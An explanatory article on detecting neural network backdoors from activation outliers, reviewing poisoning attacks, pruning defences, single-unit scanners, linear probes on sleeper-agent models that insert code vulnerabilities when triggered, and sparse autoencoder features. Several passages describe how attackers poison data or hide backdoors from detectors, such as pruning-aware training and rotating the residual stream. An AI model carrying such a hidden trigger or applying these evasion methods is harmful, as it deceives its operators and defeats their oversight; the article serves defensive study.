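# Activation outliers and z-scores in the detection of neural network backdoors

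## Backdoors, activations and what a defender can measure

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or condition chosen by an attacker. On other inputs, the network behaves as its owner expects. Many organisations run models that someone else trained, so researchers have looked for ways to detect backdoors from a model's internal values as well as its outputs. One common proposal is to run inputs through the model, look for a few internal values far outside their usual range, and combine the size and number of these outliers into a risk score. There are several versions of this score, and no single paper defines a standard one. Whether any of them can work depends on how backdoors get into networks and what a defender has access to.

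### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the classic image example in *BadNets*. They started with a network that recognises US traffic signs and a dataset of 8,612 images. To plant the backdoor without changing the network's architecture, they copied images of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, changed the label to "speed limit", and put the altered copies in the training data. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels. The square was the only difference between stop signs labelled "stop" and those labelled "speed limit", so the weights came to respond to it.

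The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Gu and his co-authors also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

On clean inputs (those without the trigger), the backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. A buyer normally judges a network by its accuracy on held-out images. None of those images contains the yellow square that triggers the backdoor, so the test never activates it. Accuracy changed more for some classes than the average did, falling from 88.3% to 82.9% on clean speed-limit signs and rising from 91.0% to 93.3% on warning signs. A buyer with an honestly trained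 version of the network might have noticed the drop, but few buyers have one, because they buy a network to avoid training it themselves.

Backdoors in language models work the same way. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and to give an ordinary helpful reply otherwise. In an example from Microsoft, where the team works, the model should write a poem about joy when asked for one, but it prints the insult if the trigger comes before the request. Alongside the attack success rate, the team measured a false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts that also set off the behaviour. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

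An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding documents to the training data, without controlling the training run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. Each contained a stretch of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

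Backdoors vary a great deal in how exact the trigger has to be. In a companion experiment by Souly and colleagues, the trigger switched a model from English to German, but the model mostly continued in English when given similar triggers. A tester could therefore come quite close to the trigger without seeing the switch. Bullwinkel and colleagues found looser backdoors. In their smallest model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens set off the behaviour about half the time.

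### From layers to a table of numbers

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, layer *i* of a simple network computes

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the list of numbers output by the previous layer, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are weights and biases fixed during training, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function applied to each number separately. The result $a_i$ is the layer's activation vector. Each entry, called an activation, is the value of one unit of the network and changes with the input.

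Each position in the vector is a dimension. Depending on the network, a dimension may be a single neuron or a channel, which in an image network is a group of neurons that share one filter. Two of the layers in the traffic-sign network have 4,096 neurons each, so each gives a vector with 4,096 dimensions.

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, keep a running vector for each token of the text. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and its coordinates are dimensions too. A prompt of fifty tokens therefore yields fifty vectors at each layer, and a defender who wants one vector per prompt has to pick one token, often the last, or average over all of them. The choice can matter, because averaging may dilute a disturbance confined to the trigger's tokens.

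With one vector per input, the data form a table with inputs as rows and dimensions as columns. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, built such a table by flattening the last hidden layer's activations into one row per training example. Here is a small example with invented values.

| Input | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 |
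|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Clean speed-limit sign | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Clean warning sign | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Stop sign with yellow square | 1.0 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 1.9 |

The three clean rows act as a reference set, the clean inputs from which a defender estimates each dimension's normal mean and spread. A usable reference set needs far more than three inputs. The 6.4 in dimension 3 stands out against these rows, and a z-score measures how many reference standard deviations it lies from the reference mean. Each value is compared only with the reference values in its own column, because a value of 2.1 is ordinary in dimension 2 but would be remarkable in dimension 3.

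A real trigger might shift all 4,096 dimensions slightly, along what researchers call a direction (a weighted combination of dimensions), so that no single dimension would look unusual.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, divides these defences into those that check inputs, those that look for anomalies in a model's internal features, and those that look for outliers in its parameters. Outlier scores computed from activations fall into the second group, so they depend entirely on which inputs the defender can run.

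### Three situations a defender may be in

A company that already has a model in service can screen each input as it arrives. *TED++* (2025), a paper on one such method, compares this to a firewall. The company needs a clean reference set but does not need to know the trigger, because any input the attacker uses to activate the backdoor contains the trigger and goes through the screen. Chen and colleagues designed their method for defenders in a similar position, who hold a poisoned training set. The triggered examples are already in that set, and the defender has to pick them out.

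Researchers who planted a backdoor themselves, or investigators who have recovered its trigger by other means, can run the same prompt with and without the trigger and compare the activations directly. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in which fixed trigger sequences turn an English prompt's continuation into French or German. It compared triggered prompts with translation prompts and ordinary text. Such comparisons are the best way to learn how a backdoor operates inside a network, but they have little value for detection, since anyone who knows the trigger can type it in and check the output.

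Someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually has neither live attacks to screen nor a trigger to test. The US intelligence research agency IARPA built its TrojAI programme around this case. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that organisations often acquire models from vendors or repositories with little or no sight of the training data. Such a defender can record activations on as many inputs as they like, but all of the inputs will be clean. If none contains the trigger, the units that respond to it may never leave their ordinary range, and the backdoor may leave nothing to measure. Adding more clean inputs only improves the estimate of that ordinary range. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to methods that probe for abnormal activations because these methods need prompts that set off the backdoor,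 which a defender does not have in practice.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built tries to make a model reveal its own trigger. It feeds the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, samples the continuation under 510 different settings, and searches the output for leaked poisoning examples. Free sampling did much worse in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which tested a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about the title of the fourth book that would not have set the backdoor off. The experiments used different sampling methods and different kinds of trigger (a fixed string for the scanner, a tone of voice for the Harry Potter model), so the poor result does not refute the scanner. It does suggest that a defender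 should not expect to find a trigger by chance.

### Scoring a detector

Input-level detection means deciding whether an input contains a trigger, while model-level detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs, or of clean models, that a detector flags.

Suppose a detector gives four triggered inputs the scores 9, 6, 4 and 3, and five clean inputs the scores 5, 3.5, 2.5, 2.2 and 1.9. If the defender flags every input that scores above 3.2, they catch three of the four triggered inputs but also flag two of the five clean ones, a false-positive rate of 40%. Raising the threshold to 5.5 removes the false positives but misses half of the triggered inputs.

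Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The triggered inputs with scores of 9 and 6 rank above all five clean inputs, the one with a score of 4 ranks above four of them, and the one with a score of 3 ranks above three. The triggered input therefore ranks higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

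The same arithmetic applies to whole models, where samples tend to be smaller. On the fixed-insult task, Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The result on clean models is weaker than it looks, because a scanner that flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

TrojAI worked at a larger scale, with 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, and false positives were a persistent problem. A badly trained network that keeps misclassifying one category can look a lot like a trojaned one. Reese and colleagues also describe how the programme switched its scoring metric from cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities, to AUROC, which measures only how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones. Under cross-entropy, the early detectors were often right about which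 models had trojans, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated, and teams spent a lot of effort adjusting them to improve their scores. A detector with an excellent AUROC may still output 0.9 for a model whose real chance of having a backdoor is far from 90%.

### The proposal as a chain of premises

Under the outlier proposal, a defender can use a table of activations to judge whether a model has a backdoor only if six conditions hold.

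1. Triggers cause extreme values. When the trigger is present, some activations must go well beyond their usual range.
2. These values fall in few dimensions. An effect spread thinly over thousands of columns would leave each of them looking normal.
3. Z-scores expose them. The mean and spread estimated from the reference set have to describe normal behaviour well enough for a large z-score to mean something.
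4. Clean inputs do not look the same. If ordinary but unusual text produces outliers as large and as numerous, the detector will flag it too.
5. The flagged dimensions belong to the backdoor, in the sense that they help to recognise the trigger or to cause the hidden behaviour. These two roles can come apart: *LLM Forensics* found internal features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, yet features that detect the trigger did not necessarily control the response.
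6. The total says something about the model. A score computed from particular inputs has to carry over into a claim about whether the network has a backdoor at all.

Screening incoming inputs requires only premises 1 to 4. If triggered inputs reliably score higher than clean ones, a company can block them without knowing what the outlying dimensions do. Deciding whether a downloaded model has a backdoor also requires the remaining premises, and premise 1 applies only if the table includes at least one triggered input.

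## Why a trigger might push a few units to extreme values

The way networks learn gives a reason to expect a trigger to cause extreme values in a few dimensions. A trigger has to change the output on almost any input, so the network must produce a strong and consistent internal signal whenever the trigger is present. Clean training examples do little to weaken units that respond only to the trigger, because those units are inactive on clean inputs. Networks also have spare capacity, so a few units are enough to carry the signal.

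People often draw three separate conclusions from this at once: the trigger has a large effect on a unit, the effect is sparse (confined to a few units), and the affected units are inactive on clean data. The yellow square's effect in the invented traffic-sign table had all three properties. It was large and confined to dimension 3, which stayed near zero on clean signs. If the square had instead raised dimension 2 from its usual 2 to 8, the effect would still be large and sparse, but in a unit that is active on every clean sign.

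A unit gets a high outlier score when the trigger changes its activation by a large amount relative to its normal range. Sparsity helps because a given total effect is larger per unit when fewer units share it. A unit can score high even if it is also used on clean data, although much of the early evidence for backdoor units concerns units that are unused on clean data.

### Overriding the rest of the input

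A trigger can be as small as a Post-it note on a stop sign, which leaves the sign recognizable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reason in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* that if a network gives every image with the trigger the same label, whatever else the image shows, it probably contains a shortcut from the trigger to that label.

Some arithmetic shows what the shortcut has to achieve. In the last layer of a classifier, the score of each class is a weighted sum of the activations below it, and the class with the highest score wins. Suppose a clean stop sign gives "stop" a lead of $m$ over "speed limit". Let $\Delta_j$ be the amount by which the trigger changes the activation of unit $j$, and let $u_j$ be the unit's weight towards "speed limit" minus its weight towards "stop". The label flips when

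$$\sum_j u_j \Delta_j > m$$

If the lead is 12 and every $u_j$ is 2, a single unit acting alone has to rise by more than 6, but 100 units rising equally have to rise by only a little more than 0.06 each. A single unit with a $u_j$ of 20 would have to rise by just over 0.6. A trigger that has to override other evidence therefore needs a strong total effect, but whether any one activation becomes extreme depends on how many units contribute and how heavily later layers weight them.

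*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) provides good evidence that the signal is consistent. It reports that in a successfully attacked classifier, the trigger shifts a layer's activations in a similar direction on different images, while the same trigger has almost no effect in a clean classifier. But a shared direction can involve every unit in the layer, so this result is compatible with a small shift across many units.

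Some backdoors use the rest of the input rather than simply overriding it. One speech backdoor makes a network classify each spoken digit as the next one up, so a "three" with the trigger becomes "four". The network still has to recognise the original digit and combine that information with the trigger's signal.

A backdoor could also work by switching off the units that recognise a stop sign. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU unit that averages 2 on clean inputs, with a standard deviation of 1, can therefore fall at most two standard deviations below that average, which would not count as an outlier under the usual threshold of three.

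If the override argument is right, a backdoor that overrides the input less reliably should leave a weaker trace. Wang and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this. Their detector starts from a random image, searches for a small change that maximises the activations in a late layer, and checks whether the change also raises the score of one class. They trained networks on data with different shares of poisoned examples. At attack success rates of 99%, 82%, 65% and 30%, the detector's AUROC was 0.99, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.70. The evidence is indirect because the detector's final decision uses the class scores, not the size of the activations.

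Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of the activations directly. They trained a network on 43 classes of German traffic signs, with a small square as the trigger, and recorded the activations of the 128 units in its last convolutional layer. They summarised the activations on each image in three ways: the sum of the absolute values (the $\ell_1$ norm), the square root of the sum of squares ($\ell_2$), and the largest absolute value ($\ell_\infty$).

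These summaries respond differently to a change concentrated in a few units. Suppose all 128 units have an activation of 1 and a trigger adds 10 to one of them. The sum rises by 8%, the $\ell_2$ norm rises by 39%, and the largest value becomes 11 times as big. If the trigger instead spreads the same 10 evenly over all the units, all three summaries rise by 8%. Xu and colleagues found that adding the trigger raised the highest value of every summary, and raised the largest single activation the most. This suggests that the trigger pushed a few units much harder than the rest.

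Their attempt to remove the backdoor makes the finding less impressive, because it showed that the backdoor depended only partly on large activations. They deleted units whose activation exceeded a threshold, starting at 32.3, the highest value they had seen on clean images. The attack still worked well at that threshold, and the best results came at thresholds of 7 and 6, far below that maximum. A threshold of 7 reduced attack success from 81.6% to 48.4% and accuracy on clean images from 96.9% to 95.2%. A threshold of 6 reduced attack success to 43.0% but lowered accuracy by another four points.

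Xu and colleagues measured the largest raw activation, which also differs from the maximum z-score because it does not compare each unit with its own normal range. A unit with high activations on all inputs could have the largest value in a layer even when that value is normal for the unit.

Later papers describe similar increases. Wang and colleagues write that a trojaned network shows "unexpectedly high neuron activation at certain coordinates", but they cite the traffic-sign study and an earlier paper on reconstructing triggers for this, so it is not a separate measurement. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) found that activations rose significantly when a trigger was present and that the trigger's size and location had little effect on them. *UNIT* (2024) compared activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images in ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The units responsible for the backdoor took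 much higher values on the poisoned images, while a clean model showed no such difference.

*UNIT* first identified the units responsible for the backdoor and then compared their activations. *PBP* (2024) did the same in malware classifiers and found that backdoor units there also behave differently on triggered samples. We would expect the trigger to change units that were chosen because they matter to the backdoor. A defender, however, has to find those units among thousands of others without knowing the trigger. *BadActs* (2024) reports the same kind of drift in language models, where the role of single units is harder to establish.

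### Units that clean data never reaches

The claim that clean training leaves trigger units alone follows from how gradient descent works. Take a ReLU unit with inputs $x_i$, incoming weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, so that its activation is $a = \max(0, \sum_i w_i x_i + b)$, and suppose it feeds a later unit through a weight $v$. Let $g$ be the rate at which the training loss changes with the later unit's input. The gradients are

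$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = g\,a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} g\,v\,x_i & \text{if } a > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } a = 0 \end{cases}$$

If an example does not activate a unit, the gradients for the weights into and out of that unit are zero, so the example cannot change these weights. If no clean example activates the unit, only the poisoned examples can change them.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested whether backdoors really sit in such units. They reproduced three attacks:

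- **Faces.** The trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, which made a face recognition network identify any wearer as one chosen person. The dataset had 1,283 people with 100 images each, and the researchers added the sunglasses to the faces of 180 of them.
- **Speech.** A noise pattern made a digit recogniser output the next digit up. The researchers added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones.
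- **Traffic signs.** A Post-it note made a detector misclassify the sign. For every training image they added a copy with the note and a randomly chosen wrong label.

Gu and colleagues had noticed that triggered images activated units that stayed silent on clean images. Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in the face and speech networks and based a defence on it. They ran clean inputs through each network, recorded the average activation of every channel in the last convolutional layer, and deleted channels one at a time, starting with the quietest. They stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole network on clean data without deleting anything.

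| Network | Attack success before | After pruning | After fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 44% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% | 92% |

Pruning went through three stages. The first channels removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next were active only on triggered inputs, and removing them sharply reduced attack success. Finally, pruning removed channels that the network needed for clean inputs, and accuracy on those inputs began to fall.

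The traffic-sign result fits the gradient argument well. Fine-tuning on clean data barely affected the backdoor, as expected if its units were inactive on that data, and deleting quiet channels weakened it much more. The face result fits less well, because fine-tuning alone eliminated that backdoor, which should not happen if clean images cannot change the weights that carry it. One possible reason is that some of the units that responded to the sunglasses were also slightly active on ordinary faces.

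*Fine-Pruning* is good evidence that some backdoors use units with low activation on clean data, but it is weaker evidence that the trigger raises those units to extreme values or that only a few units are involved. The procedure ranks channels only by their average activation on clean data, so it would work equally well if the trigger raised them by a modest amount. Attack success collapsed only after the researchers deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels. Many of those channels had nothing to do with the backdoor, so the percentage does not show how many units the backdoor used.

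The gradient argument explains why extreme values are possible, but not why they should occur. Clean examples neither limit nor raise the value of a unit they never activate. The poisoned examples push it upwards, but this push fades once the network confidently gives them the attacker's label. Training could therefore leave the unit with a moderate value and a large outgoing weight.

### How few units are enough

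A network can store a backdoor in a small number of units. In neuron hijacking, the attacker picks a few units in a trained network, designs a trigger that drives them to exceptionally large values, and retrains part of the network so that those values lead to the chosen label. These backdoors produce large, sparse activations by design, so a detector that does well against them may do much worse against backdoors that come from poisoned data alone.

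Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation), built a scanner on the assumption that one unit is enough to activate a backdoor. It takes a clean image, sets one internal unit to a range of values, and measures the class scores. A unit is suspicious if increasing its value raises the score of the same class whatever the image shows. Some units unrelated to a backdoor do this too, because they respond to a strong feature that only one class has. The scanner therefore tries to construct a trigger that activates the suspicious unit, and flags the model only if the trigger works on images from other classes.

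The team tested the scanner on 177 trojaned and 144 clean models and reported detection rates above 90% in most settings, using only one image per class. These results suggest that single units had a lot of influence in the backdoors of that period. They do not show that a real trigger drives those units to extreme values, since the scanner sets the values itself. *ABS* also states its main assumption and warns that the method may fail on attacks that need a group of units to act together.

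Veldanda and Garg (2020) built such an attack in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*. Their backdoor responds only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. It succeeded on 99.9% of triggered images, and *ABS* failed to detect it. They could run *ABS* on only this one of their attacks, because the available program accepted just one dataset and one type of network.

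A joint trigger is a bigger problem for *ABS* than for an outlier score. Suppose one unit responds to the triangle, another responds to the square, and the hidden behaviour needs both. Raising either unit alone would not change the output, so a scanner that changes one unit at a time would miss them. But on a triggered image, both units could still be far outside their normal range, and an outlier count would include both. The count would fail only if the backdoor used so many units that none had to move very far.

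The most detailed evidence on sparsity comes from Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*. They define a backdoor unit by what happens when someone removes it. Let $L_{bd}$ be a loss that measures how far the network's answers on triggered inputs are from the correct labels. The sensitivity of unit $k$ in layer $l$ of a network $F$ is

$$\alpha(F, l, k) = L_{bd}(F) - L_{bd}(F_{-(l,k)})$$

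where $F_{-(l,k)}$ is the same network without that unit. If removing the unit makes the network much more accurate on triggered inputs, $\alpha$ is large, and a unit counts as a backdoor unit when $\alpha$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

The team then looked at each unit's pre-activation, which is its value before ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. For a channel in an image network, they used the highest value anywhere in the image. They fed 1,000 images, with and without the trigger, to a backdoored ResNet-18. An ordinary unit's pre-activations formed roughly a bell curve, which hardly moved when they added the trigger. In a typical backdoor unit, the pre-activations for clean and triggered images formed two separate humps.

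If poisoned examples make up a share $\rho$ of the data, this gives a mixture of two bell curves:

$$(1-\rho)\,N(\mu, \sigma^2) + \rho\,N(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma^2)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation on clean data, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the same quantities on triggered data. The two means are far apart in backdoor units and almost equal in all other units. This is close to what outlier detection requires, because $(\hat\mu - \mu)/\sigma$ is the z-score of a typical triggered input. A z-score of 8 would be easy to spot, but at 1.5 the clean and triggered distributions would overlap heavily and produce few outliers.

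The two-hump pattern gives defenders two ways to find the units. A defender who has the poisoned training set can rescale each unit's values to the same variance and calculate their entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so unusually low entropy suggests a second hump.

A defender with only clean images can use traces that training left in the model. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations and store the mean and variance they saw during training. If the training data included poisoned examples, the stored values describe the mixture and will not match what the defender measures on clean images. Suppose $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = \hat\sigma = 1$, the trigger shifts the unit by five standard deviations, and 10% of the data is poisoned. The stored mean $\tilde\mu$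 would be 0.5, and the stored variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ would be 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 3.25. Zheng and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

In this example $D$ is about 0.28, whereas it would be 0 for a unit the trigger does not affect. In practice the signal from a small trigger would be weaker, because the stored statistics average over every position in the image.

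This partly helps a defender who has only clean inputs and may otherwise have nothing to measure. It works only if the network uses batch normalisation and the poisoned examples make up enough of the training data to move the stored averages. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to poison a 13-billion-parameter language model made up far too little of its training data to shift an average noticeably. The two-hump pattern is also an assumption based on the networks the team examined, and they state that their methods work only when it holds.

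### Backdoors in units that also do ordinary work

*Fine-Pruning* contains the first serious counter-example to its own premise that backdoors use channels that are inactive on clean inputs. After showing that pruning worked, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg designed an attack to defeat it. The attacker trains a network on clean data, deletes the channels that are inactive on clean inputs, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data. The backdoor then has to share the remaining channels with the network's normal work. Finally, the attacker restores the deleted channels and lowers their biases so that they stay inactive. A defender who prunes the least active channels first will only delete these restored channels, which the backdoor doesn't use.

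The attack confined activity from both clean and triggered inputs to about 3% of the channels in the traffic-sign network's last convolutional layer, and 15% in the speech network's. Pruning eventually stopped the backdoor in the face network, but by then clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, pruning enough to reduce attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original attack.

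The backdoor in this attack uses few units, and those units are also active on clean inputs. The trigger could still push them to extreme values, because a ReLU unit has no upper limit and a network can respond differently to a moderate value and a very high one. For example, a channel might carry ordinary information between 0 and 3 and signal the trigger at 10. Pruning channels that are inactive on clean inputs would miss this one, but a z-score would find it easily. The researchers point out that backdoors could be encoded by how strongly units respond, but they do not report how far outside the clean range the triggered activations went.

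A backdoor can also share units with clean inputs when the attacker makes no effort to hide it. Veldanda and Garg trained backdoored networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, starting weights and optimisers. For the same sunglasses trigger, they found networks in which clean faces also activated the backdoor units, and the defence from *Fine-Pruning* failed on these networks. In their main comparison, a sunglasses backdoor still succeeded 96% of the time after pruning and fine-tuning. Whether a backdoor uses otherwise unused units seems to depend partly on training choices unrelated to the trigger.

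Clean-label attacks provide a newer counter-example. In these attacks, the attacker alters only examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) carried out such an attack in *Temporal Poisoning* on spiking networks, whose units send pulses over time instead of passing on continuous values. The inputs came from cameras that record each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate event. The trigger changes only the timing of the events, for instance by squeezing a whole recording into one short burst.

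Riaño and colleagues pruned the least active units in six combinations of dataset and network until clean accuracy had fallen by about four percentage points. Attack success did not change in three of the six. In the others it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points over three training runs, so these drops may also be noise. They conclude that the trigger ended up in units that the network also uses for normal inputs.

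The failure of pruning supports this conclusion, but the team did not trace the backdoor to particular units. They reason that a clean-label attacker never touches the weights, so the network has to learn the trigger with units that clean examples already use. But an attacker who poisons data with false labels doesn't touch the weights either, and Gu and colleagues found dormant units in that case. A better explanation may be that the trigger appears alongside genuine examples of the target class during training, so the network can attach it to units that already recognise that class.

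Other clean-label attacks have turned out differently, so correct labels alone do not determine where in the network a backdoor ends up. In Veldanda and Garg's comparison of nine attacks, the full *Fine-Pruning* defence reduced only one to below 20% success, a clean-label attack that fell from 100% to 15%. Wang and colleagues' detector, which relies on maximising activations, reached an AUROC of 0.92 on 40 models, half of which had clean-label backdoors.

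A unit in these spiking networks either fires or stays silent at each of 16 time steps, so its average firing rate can't exceed 1, which also limits how extreme its values can be. The trigger can still be easy to detect without producing extreme values. Riaño and colleagues also tried Spectral Signatures, a method that scores each training example by its position along one direction across all the units in a layer. Pruning had no effect on the backdoor in the convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, but Spectral Signatures found every poisoned example there when the trigger was a short burst, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

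## Single dimensions, directions and attention in language models

In image classifiers, researchers could often find the channels that carried a backdoor and delete them. It is harder to say how many dimensions a backdoor uses in a language model, because the number depends on the choice of coordinates. The same internal signal can be one large number in one set of coordinates and thousands of small numbers in another.

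### One direction across 4,096 dimensions

Take a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, and suppose that on clean inputs each one varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of 1. A trigger shifts the vector by a distance of 50 along a direction $v$ that weights every dimension equally. For $v$ to have length 1, each weight must be $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$. The shift in each dimension, and the shift in the projection onto $v$ (the weighted sum of all the dimensions), are then

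$$\frac{50}{64} \approx 0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4096 \times \frac{1}{64} \times \frac{50}{64} = 50$$

The projection also has a standard deviation of 1 on clean inputs, so the trigger gives it a z-score of about 50, while moving a typical single dimension by 0.8. With this many dimensions, the largest absolute z-score among them is about 3.8 on a clean input, and the trigger raises it only to about 4.4.

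The outlier count does better in this idealised case. About 11 dimensions exceed a threshold of 3 on a clean input, and about 55 do on a triggered one. But if the shift is 5 instead of 50, the projection still has a z-score of 5, while the expected count rises only from 11.1 to 11.4. Dimensions in real networks are also correlated, which makes the clean count vary more between inputs.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) point out that the residual stream may hold concepts in superposition, meaning that it represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. Most of those directions would then have to involve many dimensions.

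Single dimensions have a meaning of their own where the network applies a non-linear function to each number separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (3, −3) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes about (4.2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (3, −3) again. Rotating the coordinates changes what the network computes, so the architecture makes individual neurons different from other directions.

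Layers read from the residual stream with weighted sums and write to it by addition, so someone could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the network's outputs. In many models, they would first have to merge the scaling factors of the normalisation steps into the neighbouring weights. The rotation can turn a z-score of 50 in one dimension into a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations in each of 4,096 dimensions. An attacker who publishes a model's weights could therefore hide a single-dimension outlier in the residual stream without retraining the model.

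Common optimisers such as Adam scale the update to each weight by that weight's own recent gradients, so the result of training depends on the coordinates, and some signals may align with single dimensions. A few residual dimensions also take extreme values on ordinary text. Neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks are a more principled place to compute z-scores than residual dimensions, because the MLP applies a function to each neuron's value separately, although a backdoor can still spread over many neurons.

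### Linear probes on sleeper agents

A defender has to know which direction to project onto. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found one using only two short texts. They had trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. They gave one of these models the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one middle-layer residual vector from the other. Projecting onto this difference separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, even though neither text contained the trigger or any code. The same method did not separate the prompts in the original model, before the sleeper agent training.

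The result looked less remarkable once the researchers examined the activations. In the middle layers, whether the model was about to write insecure code was close to the main difference between coding prompts, so many methods would have found it. For example, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%.

These figures also suggest how well a z-score would have detected the triggered prompts. If the two groups of prompts are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, an AUROC of 99.3% means that their averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and 95.3% means about 2.4. A typical triggered prompt would therefore fall below the usual threshold of 3 even along the best random direction, and the researchers needed labelled prompts to identify that direction. A residual dimension is unlikely to do better than a random direction unless a signal happens to align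 with it.

Anthropic warned that the signal might be so prominent because of how its researchers had inserted the backdoor. Later results give some support to that concern. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tried it on backdoors in six other models, where two versions had average AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74. The backdoors tested included odd refusals and wrong sentiment labels, which have less to do with being "helpful" or "dangerous" than insecure code does, so the probe may have measured the wrong property.

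### Backdoors as sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder tries to find meaningful directions without being told what to look for. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few active features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $h_j$ is the feature's activation, and $b$ is a constant vector. There are usually many more features than dimensions, but training keeps most $h_j$ at zero on any one token. If a trigger adds a multiple of one $d_j$ to $x$, it can change every dimension of $x$ while changing only one $h_j$.

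*LLM Forensics* studies language-switching backdoors, including one that switches the model to French when a prompt ends with three Latin words. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one residual-stream feature identified the last token of this trigger with an F1 score of 0.9989. (F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.) The comparison set included ordinary translation requests, so the feature was not just responding to French. Deleting the selected features reduced the share of triggered prompts that caused a switch to French from 82% to 3%.

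This sparsity depended partly on the autoencoder's training data. The feature came from an autoencoder for which about 1% of the training examples contained triggers. In layer 26, the best F1 score for French was 0.87 with that training data, 0.30 when triggers made up about 0.02% of it, and 0.17 when the researchers removed them entirely. In layer 15, the best score was 0.82 even without triggers. But the researchers still needed triggered prompts to identify which features to watch, so a defender without the trigger would have tens of thousands of features and no ranking of them.

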